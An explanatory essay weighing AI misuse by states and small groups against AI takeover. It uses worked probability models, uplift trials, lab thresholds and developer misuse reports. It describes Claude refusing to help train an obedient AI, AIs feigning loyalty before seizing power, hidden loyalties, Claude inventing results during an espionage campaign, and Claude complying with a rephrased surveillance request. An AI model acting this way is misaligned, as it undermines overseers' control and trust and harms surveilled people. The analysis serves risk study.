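In his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin ranks war above dictatorship as a danger from AI. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and a totalitarian state taking over the world as moderate to high in severity but fairly low in plausibility. He thinks terrorism with mass casualties may be comparable to war. History might suggest the opposite ranking of war and dictatorship, since the estimate of 262 million is about six times the number of people who died in combat in the same century.

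Martin points out that new technologies have often been destructive because they were used in war. AI could also make war more likely by undermining deterrence or helping states develop weapons in secret. In one scenario, a dispute over Taiwan and a race to build advanced AI lead to a war fought with drone swarms, biological weapons and new nuclear weapons.

In the scenario closest to Amodei's fear, China gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world. Martin gave it 6 out of 10 for severity and 2 for plausibility, because it requires several unlikely things to happen together. He says his scores come from "initial intuition and judgement" and not from rigorous evidence. He also drew on a 2019 survey that asked researchers how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

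Some of the wars in the Center's scenarios are not misuse as this report defines it. In one, a fault in a Russian AI monitoring system causes a false alarm and NATO attacks first. Leaving out such accidents would weaken the case for ranking war first.

The historical record of deaths is compatible with the Center's ranking, which is based on what could permanently destroy humanity's potential. The dictatorships behind most of the twentieth century's killing eventually fell or changed, but a large enough war could do irreversible damage. Dictatorship would deserve a higher rank if AI removed the usual ways such governments end.

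## The reply that seizing power needs AI that obeys

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI gains nothing if the AI doesn't do what he wants. This is the best reply from those who think misalignment becomes the larger danger at high capability. They can accept that some leaders want more power and that better AI could give it to them. But an AI able to take over a country for its owner could also take it over for itself, so if alignment fails, an attempted coup turns into an AI takeover.

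Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept the core of this reply. They argue that nobody could set up a dictatorship using AI that outdoes people at every kind of intellectual work unless they could control that AI. They add that alignment comes in degrees and may not last. An AI is "statically" aligned with a ruler if its goals match his today, and "dynamically" aligned if they keep matching when he changes his mind. Static alignment might be enough for a single attack, but running a country for decades would take dynamic alignment, so the reply applies more to lasting rule than to one act of destruction.

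People disagree widely about how likely powerful AI is to obey. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. If that is right, a leader who tries to seize power with such AI has almost no chance of keeping it. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes instead that AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that states could then become more totalitarian and more stable than any before them.

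### A worked example

Suppose that a company or government has AI capable of taking over a country, and that the chance it obeys the people who control it is *a*. Suppose also that:

- there is a 10 per cent chance that someone with access tries to seize power;
- if the AI obeys, the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success;
- if the AI doesn't obey, there is a 50 per cent chance that it takes over for itself.

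The chances of the two kinds of takeover are then

human takeover = *a* × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05*a*

AI takeover = (1 − *a*) × 0.5 = 0.5(1 − *a*)

They are equal when *a* = 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91.

| Chance that the AI obeys | Human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 91% | about 4.5% | about 4.5% |
| 99% | 4.95% | 0.5% |

AI takeover is ten times as likely as human takeover in the top row, but about a tenth as likely in the bottom row. All the inputs are guesses, and changing them moves the point where the risks are equal. That point would fall to about 0.71 if the chance that someone tries to seize power were 40 per cent, and rise to about 0.99 if it were 1 per cent.

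The reply is right that human takeover depends on AI obedience, but the effect is small here. From the top row to the bottom row, the chance of human takeover only doubles, while the chance of AI takeover falls fiftyfold. In the top row, AI takeover is more likely than human takeover mainly because it doesn't require a person who wants power and dares to try to seize it.

The inputs probably also affect each other. Someone planning a coup has to hide the AI's work from colleagues who would normally check it, since most of them would object. With fewer people watching, a disloyal AI would have a better chance of taking over. But a leader who doubts the AI's loyalty may decide not to attempt a coup.

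### Coups and repression without loyal AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that coups are a risk whether or not alignment succeeds. People are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, but a misaligned AI might pretend to be loyal. The coup might then succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The country would still have lost its legitimate government to the coup.

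Suppose half of all disobedient systems would go along with a plotter in this way and help as effectively as a loyal system would. If *a* is 0.5, the chance of a successful coup then rises from 2.5 to 3.75 per cent. That is still far below the 25 per cent chance of AI takeover, and some of the extra coups would end in AI takeover. Forethought is right that misalignment doesn't prevent coups. This doesn't make human takeover the larger risk, but it does give people who mainly fear AI takeover a reason to care about preventing coups.

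Another answer to the reply is that much state misuse, such as the surveillance of the Uyghurs, needs only moderately capable AI. A face-recognition system has no plans of its own and could not seize power. It doesn't have to be very reliable either, because a government willing to jail innocent people could still use a system that picked out the wrong person one time in twenty. A weapons laboratory could also use an unreliable AI if its own scientists checked the AI's designs before building anything.

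This answer works better for repression and weapons than for coups. The coups described in Forethought's April 2025 report need AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of the time. AI that good might also be able to take over by itself. The AI's obedience therefore matters most when a few people seize power by replacing nearly everyone else with machines.

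### Making AI obey can help the wrong people

If seizing power needs AI that obeys, then research that makes AI obey also helps people who want to seize power. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.99 in the example is still well worth it, because the total chance of takeover falls from 27.5 to about 5.5 per cent, though nearly all of the remaining risk comes from people using obedient AI. More obedience lowers the total as long as a disobedient AI is more likely to take over than people with an obedient one are.

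Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked for this trade-off in the methods that companies use. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. "Constitutional AI" replaces most of those people with another AI that follows written principles. Its inventors acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. In representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activity directly, which can make the model either more honest or less honest.

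The last method requires access to a model's inner workings, which for a closed model is mostly limited to the developer's own staff. They may want power themselves or work for a government that does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their worry mainly on the difficulty of using an unaligned AI for anything complicated. They call the question "necessarily speculative" and examine only a few methods. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it is.

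They also suggest ways to reduce one risk without raising the other. Developers could align AI with everyone's interests instead of a few people's, although anyone who controls the model could retrain it. Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it unusual or hostile inputs, may not help misusers at all. A highly capable AI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably be good at it.

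An AI like that could be fully aligned with its developers' intentions and still refuse a general's order to arrest the parliament. In the worked example, it would count as disobedient, but it would not try to take over. Training AI to refuse such orders could therefore reduce the chance of human takeover without increasing the chance of AI takeover.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, sees a danger in giving AI the values it would need to do this. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he contrasts two approaches. OpenAI's public strategy is closer to having AI pursue its operator's wishes within limits. Anthropic's "constitution", a document describing how its model Claude should behave, gives Claude more values of its own. Greenblatt worries that such values could lead Claude to seek power, either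 for Anthropic or for itself. The constitution forbids takeovers, but Claude might absorb the values more deeply than the prohibition.

He also says that Claude often refuses to help train a version of another AI that simply does as it is told, although Anthropic has ordinary reasons to want one. If AI did most of a company's work, refusals like this could stop people from correcting a faulty system. An AI that can refuse someone who is seizing power can also refuse its rightful overseers, and teaching it to tell them apart would be hardest when an elected president is planning the coup.

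### Which takeover would be worse

The worked example treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. He finds current models kinder and more honest than people. Their training rewards those qualities, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness.

The right comparison, though, is between the people and the AIs that might seize power, rather than the average ones, because most would never do so. An AI that seized power would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests that their training had failed. Davidson thinks the main failure might be that the AI didn't accept human control, and that its values might still be fairly good. The people most likely to seize power are unusually self-absorbed, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Davidson admits that future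 AI may be less kind than today's, because more of its training will reward it for completing tasks.

Davidson also published *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, where it drew several objections. One reader argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants extinction, and that people who survive under a dictator might one day be free again. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed followers, and that a dictator with AI might not need any.

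A third reader argued that if alignment is hard, AI is more likely to take over and would probably have worse values if it did. In the worked example, AI takeover would then be worst in the situations where it is most likely. But another reader pointed out that if developers only just failed to align an AI, it might keep some human values.

In forum comments, Greenblatt disagrees with Davidson. He expects that people who thought carefully about their values would end up with values closer to his than AI would, because current training may leave AI with strange and very specific goals. He doesn't assume that AI takeover would kill everyone, and he considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. But he thinks a violent takeover might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

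These comparisons are about how bad each takeover would be, not how likely. They can be added to the worked example by supposing that human takeover is *k* times as bad as AI takeover. The expected harm from each is then equal when

*a* = 10 ÷ (10 + *k*)

If human takeover is twice as bad, this point falls from 0.91 to about 0.83. If it is a tenth as bad, AI takeover remains the greater worry until the AI is about 99 per cent likely to obey. We have little evidence for choosing *k*. Today's models behave well in most conversations, but none has been in a position to rule a country, and no person has ever had the power that Davidson imagines.

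### Whether the two dangers can be separated

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a takeover is either human or AI. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo argues for dropping this distinction. People now use AI mostly as a tool, but they will misuse AI agents by telling them to carry out tasks on their own. After that first instruction, an AI breaking into a defence ministry for a general would act much like one breaking in for itself.

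Ngo finds the same overlap in the technical defences. Some of the equipment for monitoring AI systems could also monitor their users. A hidden trigger planted in a model resembles a model's own hidden plan to turn against its developers, because in both cases the model behaves well until something sets it off. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders can usually oppose such a group without knowing whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

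In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger objects to a related distinction, between accidents and misuse. He thinks most of the risk that AI will destroy humanity is "structural", like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He argues that calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted.

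Some readers defended the distinction between "accident" and "misuse". One pointed out that people call the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant an accident, although the official commission found many people to blame. Several thought it important to ask whether the people who ran an AI wanted what it did, because newcomers tend to assume that every AI catastrophe requires someone who intends harm. Krueger is right that these categories leave out a lot of reckless behaviour, but that is a reason to add a category for recklessness rather than to stop asking what people intended.

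Whether a human or an AI intends to seize power affects who is responsible and what would help prevent it. The threat of prosecution may deter a general, and the threat of losing an election may deter a president, but neither would work in the same way on an AI. Retraining an AI doesn't change the ambitions of the people who use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that misuse depends heavily on social conditions, such as who has access to AI and who is watching them. Society could do much less about a sufficiently powerful AI that had already set out to take over.

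Ngo himself thinks it matters who is in the coalition. Keeping strong models closed makes sense against terrorists, but he notes that states will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Against a state's biological weapons, open models might do more for defence than for attack. His single category is more useful for detecting a seizure of power already under way than for preventing one, because persuading a president to respect an election and training an AI to accept human control are different tasks.

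### Three hard cases

A president could use AI to abolish elections, rule for five years and then lose power to the same AI, which had only pretended to be loyal. One of the readers who answered Krueger would call it an accident when a would-be dictator fails to align his AI, because his wishes make no difference if he can't achieve them. That makes sense if the AI turns on him at once. But this president would achieve his wishes for five years, so his rule would be misuse and the AI's later seizure of power would be misalignment. Ngo's coalition describes those five years well, since even the president would be wrong about who was in charge. Stopping his coup would also prevent the AI from taking power this way.

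A secret loyalty could fail differently. Suppose the head of an AI company has a model trained to secretly protect his interests. The model applies this training too broadly and destroys rival companies' data centres, which he never wanted. He is to blame for planting the loyalty, but the attack is misalignment. Ngo's argument is strong here, because auditors could use similar tests to find a hidden loyalty whether someone had planted it or it had arisen by chance. But prevention differs in the two cases. Forethought recommends security that even senior executives can't get around, which could stop an executive from planting a loyalty but couldn't stop a loyalty from arising by chance.

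Krueger's view best fits a reckless military race. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and the armies then seize power. This is misalignment, because neither government wanted it, but a purely technical explanation would leave out the rivalry that made both governments hurry. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that slowing such races would reduce both misuse and misalignment.

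If the robots had been obedient, a president could have used the same army for a coup, and different safeguards would have mattered. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on their training. That could stop a robot revolt, but not a coup by a president who controlled the switch. Forethought also suggests limiting how many of these weapons one person can command, which would hinder the president but not robots that had stopped taking orders.

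## Whether AI helps lone actors or states more

How much an obedient AI helps its user depends on what the user already has. Two simple models of this lead to opposite conclusions about who gains most.

In the substitute model, AI replaces scarce skill. Someone who knows no biology can get answers from AI that only a trained biologist could otherwise give, while a biologist learns little from them. This narrows the gap between the unskilled and the skilled, so small groups gain most. Amodei's fear of AI-assisted biological attacks is based on this model.

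In the multiplier model, AI makes a user's other resources more productive. An AI that designs a hundred new compounds overnight is little use to someone with nowhere to test them, but a state laboratory could test them all. States and large companies therefore gain most, which widens the gap between them and lone actors. The same AI system can fit this model for some tasks and the other model for others.

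### Knowledge, materials and organisation

An invented example combines the two models. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attackers have the right knowledge, obtain the materials and stay organised for long enough to finish. If these three chances are independent, then

success = knowledge × materials × organisation

A small group starts with a 0.05 chance of having the knowledge, and a 0.3 chance each of having the materials and the organisation. For a state, these chances are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95. AI then raises the chance of having the knowledge to 0.8 for the group and to 1 for the state.

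| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in proportion | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 0.45% | 7.2% | 16 times | 6.75 |
| State | 72% | 90% | 1.25 times | 18 |

AI raises the group's chance of success far more in proportion, but it raises the state's chance more in absolute terms. The overall effect also depends on how many groups and states try. If at least three groups try for every state that does, AI adds more successful attacks by groups than by states. A state's attack might kill many more people, though a state that could probably have built the weapon without AI may never have wanted to use it.

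The group's chance can't rise above 9 per cent, however good the AI's advice, because problems with materials and organisation would still defeat more than nine attempts in ten. That limit would rise if AI could also help the group plan its purchases or keep its plot secret. For example, doubling the group's figure for organisation would raise its chance of success from 7.2 to 14.4 per cent.

### Weapons that nobody can yet build

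A state's head start in knowledge comes from its own scientists, so it disappears if no scientist knows how to make the weapon. Suppose the group and the state both start at 0.01 for knowledge, and AI raises both to 0.5. The group's chance of success rises from 0.09 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and the state's from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent. Both chances rise fiftyfold, so the group no longer gains more in proportion, and the state gains ten times as many percentage points.

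These figures probably overstate the group's abilities. Inventing a weapon takes many experiments, most of which fail, and someone has to run them and work out what went wrong. A state with laboratories and test ranges could do that work much faster.

The group could catch up later if the method leaked or if a newer model could explain it to anyone. The weapon would then already be known, and the figures in the table would apply again. Better AI might therefore favour states in inventing weapons and small groups in copying them some years later.

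### Finding people and guiding drones

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests AI on two kinds of military work: finding people and writing software for drones. The company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published the study in September. It compares several Anthropic models with Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

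In one test, the models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, using only the images. In another, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a car. They could fly the drone 12 times in each trial, studying the results and correcting the software between flights.

| | Median error in locating photographs | Hits on a bright, parked car | Hits on a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
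| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 20% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

In earlier research, the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street-level images, had a median error of 151 km. They saw different pictures from the models, so the comparison is loose, but they could also look around the scene, which the models couldn't.

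A third test used invented social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. A typical file contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce its whole assessment.

This saving fits the multiplier model. A stalker with one victim can already spare two and a half hours. A security service with a million such files would need about 1,250 working years of analysts' time to read them, but a thousand copies of the model could assess them all in about eight days. Anthropic points out that the cost of analysts, rather than secrecy, protects many people from this kind of tracking. AI would remove that cost for a government that already holds its citizens' messages.

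The drone results fit the substitute model better, because few people can write guidance software. But none of the AI models wrote software that could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. The simulated camera and scenery were also much simpler than real ones. A simulation can't show whether the software would work on a real drone in battle, or whether a group could obtain the parts, build the drone and arm it.

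Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to correct their mistakes. That is reasonable for the software, but a finished weapon also depends on hardware that the study didn't test.

The study also did not measure uplift, a limitation noted in its conclusion. Measuring uplift would require people to attempt the same task with and without AI. Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves for the last few hundred metres after an operator marks the target, so Ukraine would gain little from software that only did the same. A small group might gain more, unless it could buy a ready-made tracking device. Anthropic expects AI to give small groups expertise they lack and to ease states' shortages of analysts and engineers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real users the company caught attempting surveillance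 and weapons work.

### Trials with novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This result didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to carry out laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus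 from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. From all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

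So few people finished that the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial came close to isolating the knowledge term in the worked example. People with only the internet succeeded at about the 0.05 rate assumed there, and the rate with AI was far below 0.8.

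AI helps novices much more when they work only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve some of them. With AI, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores. The researchers randomly assigned only 47 of the novices to work with or without AI, and the other ten alternated between the two.

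The contrast between the two studies suggests that AI was better at supplying answers than practical skill. In the laboratory trial, it also often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, which set them back before they needed any practical skill.

AI companies have also run smaller trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it. The other, a laboratory trial with eight people, found no evidence of uplift.

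Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which compared the AI company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet alone. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus using one of the two models. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so this comparison better measures how much releasing Beam would add to the danger. However, the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

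The two larger trials used models from 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, so their results may understate how much AI can help a novice now. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

A large effect in a trial might not raise the overall risk by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that much of the risk comes from people who already have laboratory skills.

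### Help for people with some training

Trials with novices can't show whether AI helps experts more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the cell-growing task, but most of their participants had too little experience for a good test.

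Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, support both the substitute and the multiplier models. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility, so AI seems to have made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

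However, the chemical tests found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. In another trial, five teams of three planned a biological attack with the model's help. The model helped them least with acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic's testers found that the model's instructions stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that it occasionally made errors that would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them.

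These findings are consistent if AI can supply expertise in a particular speciality to someone who already has general scientific training. It would then help a chemist who turned to terrorism more than a complete beginner, and it would also help a state laboratory that lacked one kind of expert. It might add less to a programme as large as the Soviet Union's, unless the programme was trying to make something new.

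### Thresholds for novices, experts and states

AI companies have to decide whose abilities to worry about when they set safety thresholds. The table compares the chemical and biological thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, with those in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Help for people with basic training | Help for experts or well-funded teams | Help for state programmes |
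|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Making and using known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Creating new weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | No separate chemical or biological threshold |
| OpenAI | "High": creating severe biological harm | "Critical": developing a highly dangerous new threat | No separate chemical or biological threshold |

Both companies set the lower threshold at help for novices and the higher one at help with new weapons. This fits the view that better-equipped actors become a greater concern as AI improves. But the thresholds mark when a company would strengthen its safeguards, and they aren't evidence of how much AI helps anyone.

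Neither company clearly separates states from other skilled users. OpenAI's "expert" could be a scientist working alone or one with a government laboratory. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, could be a rich terrorist group or a small state programme. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026), but the chemical and biological thresholds in version 3.4 don't mention such programmes.

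The policy does mention states in its threshold for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that include weapons development. At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no users, even "those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and doesn't commit to meeting it alone.

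A model can help a team of experts before it is good enough to replace them, as long as they can correct its mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. In September, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

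OpenAI also applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company was still using the framework in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

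### Cheap models and slow institutions

Open-weight models give small groups cheap access to AI that no company can switch off. How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the task. In another of the Frontier Red Team's tests, models estimated where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts. The median error was 26 km for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 20 km for the closed Mythos Preview, a much smaller gap than in the drone tests. A group trying to find someone from public posts would lose little by using the open-weight model.

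Small groups may also adapt to AI faster than states. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, a defence ministry may be slow to benefit, because it has to approve the purchase, install the system on classified networks, rewrite its procedures and retrain its officers.

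But small groups also have to learn how to use AI. In the computer-based trial, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Governments can also move quickly when they have to, as Ukraine has done with drones, and a secret programme with a few hundred staff might avoid many of the delays in the rest of a bureaucracy. Slow adoption is therefore more likely to delay states' gains from AI than to keep them small.

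Small groups would gain more if AI could replace practical skill as well as knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. If commercial laboratories let AI run their experiments, a group might be able to order work that its members couldn't do themselves, although the laboratories' owners could still screen the orders.

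### Data, test sites and early access

In the social media test, the researchers gave the models all the messages they needed. Outside the test, a government can order phone companies to hand over messages, while a small group has to rely on public posts and whatever it can buy or steal. Governments also hold secret records of past weapons tests, which are presumably not in the training data of public models. These records could keep a state from repeating old mistakes, and a small group would have no equivalent.

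AI's mistakes matter less to users who have somewhere to test its work. The models in the drone tests could crash a simulated drone, study the flight and try again. An army can do the same with real drones on a closed range, and a state laboratory can check an AI's biological designs by experiment. Terrorists who spent months testing armed drones would risk attracting police attention.

Computing power helps most with work that can be split among many copies of a model, such as reading a million surveillance files or searching for a new weapon. It helps less with a plot by a few people, because one copy can answer all the questions they have time to ask.

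Some organisations can also use better models than the public can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Later in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

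A state might also steal AI capabilities that a company won't release, which few small groups could do. Anthropic thinks a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters.

In the worked example, a group limited to a weaker model might raise its knowledge to only 0.4, which would halve its chance of success from 7.2 to 3.6 per cent. For a known weapon, this might only delay the group, because open-weight models keep improving while the method stays the same. For a new weapon, the delay could be long enough for a state to build it or prepare a defence before any small group could try.

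## State-affiliated use of AI models reported by developers, 2024 to 2026

Governments rarely publish how they use AI, but the companies that run the leading models can see what their customers ask for. Since 2024, some of these companies have reported that some customers spied, hacked or spread propaganda for a government. These state-affiliated actors are people or groups that investigators link to a government, with varying confidence. None of the reported cases was a catastrophe, but they show what governments and their contractors want from commercial AI and how much of the work they trust it to do.

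### Research help and early espionage, 2024 and 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first major report of state-affiliated use in February 2024. They had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate documents, and write or correct short programs. OpenAI judged that the models gave them little help with hacking beyond what they could get from other tools.

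Reported use had changed only slightly by 2025. That February, OpenAI described users, probably in China, who wanted help with software to monitor protests in Western countries and report on them to Chinese security services. In October, OpenAI still thought that hackers and propagandists were adding AI to old methods to work faster, rather than gaining new abilities.

In November 2025, Google reported that groups backed by North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI throughout their operations, from studying targets to stealing data. Google also found the first malicious programs that queried a language model while running. It considered these programs crude but a significant step towards attacks that adapt without human help.

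The same month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much larger role for AI. A group that the company calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese and state-sponsored, had used the Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

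Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and telling it to continue. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the group had to check its work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

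Some security researchers doubted that the AI had worked so independently, and complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for others to check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The complaint about evidence was fair, because Anthropic named no victims and based its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which only Anthropic could see. The doubts have weakened since other companies reported similar attacks.

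### Russian and Chinese espionage in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main espionage case involves a group whose targets and methods fit those of the Russian state. The company's findings agree with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

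The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The group took email from at least eight organisations and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied the parts.

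AI helped at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People still chose whom to attack, but otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated processes. When security companies learned to recognise the group's tools, its AI agents rebuilt them. Detection used to slow spies down because they had to make new tools by hand. Anthropic worries that attackers could now, "at least in theory", recover faster than defenders can respond.

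A second espionage case is harder to attribute. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It ran AI agents, sometimes unattended, that collected foreign military documents and searched for unknown flaws in security products. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

The group collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Yet two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. When members broke into systems themselves, they concentrated on victims inside China. They might have been contractors, trainees or students building a reputation. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage but doesn't say who, if anyone, ordered it.

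### Surveillance in Mali, China and Iran

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers all three of the country's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, roughly as many as Mali has people. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and an AI model can write a dossier on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers.

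Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which stopped further work with Claude but not the system itself, because it runs on computers in Mali with AI models stored there. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so people in the records are in real danger. The intelligence service might otherwise have hired a team of engineers or bought a similar system abroad, so AI may have lowered the system's cost rather than made it possible.

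In China, AI mostly did the work of analysts. An intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month, or at least about a hundred every working day. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and the Falun Gong movement. The files had a section for anything officials could use to put pressure on the target.

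Other Chinese users had links to local police and state security. One of them, a police academy student, got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier request but complied when the student rephrased it. A local security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual on how its staff could use AI to produce such reports.

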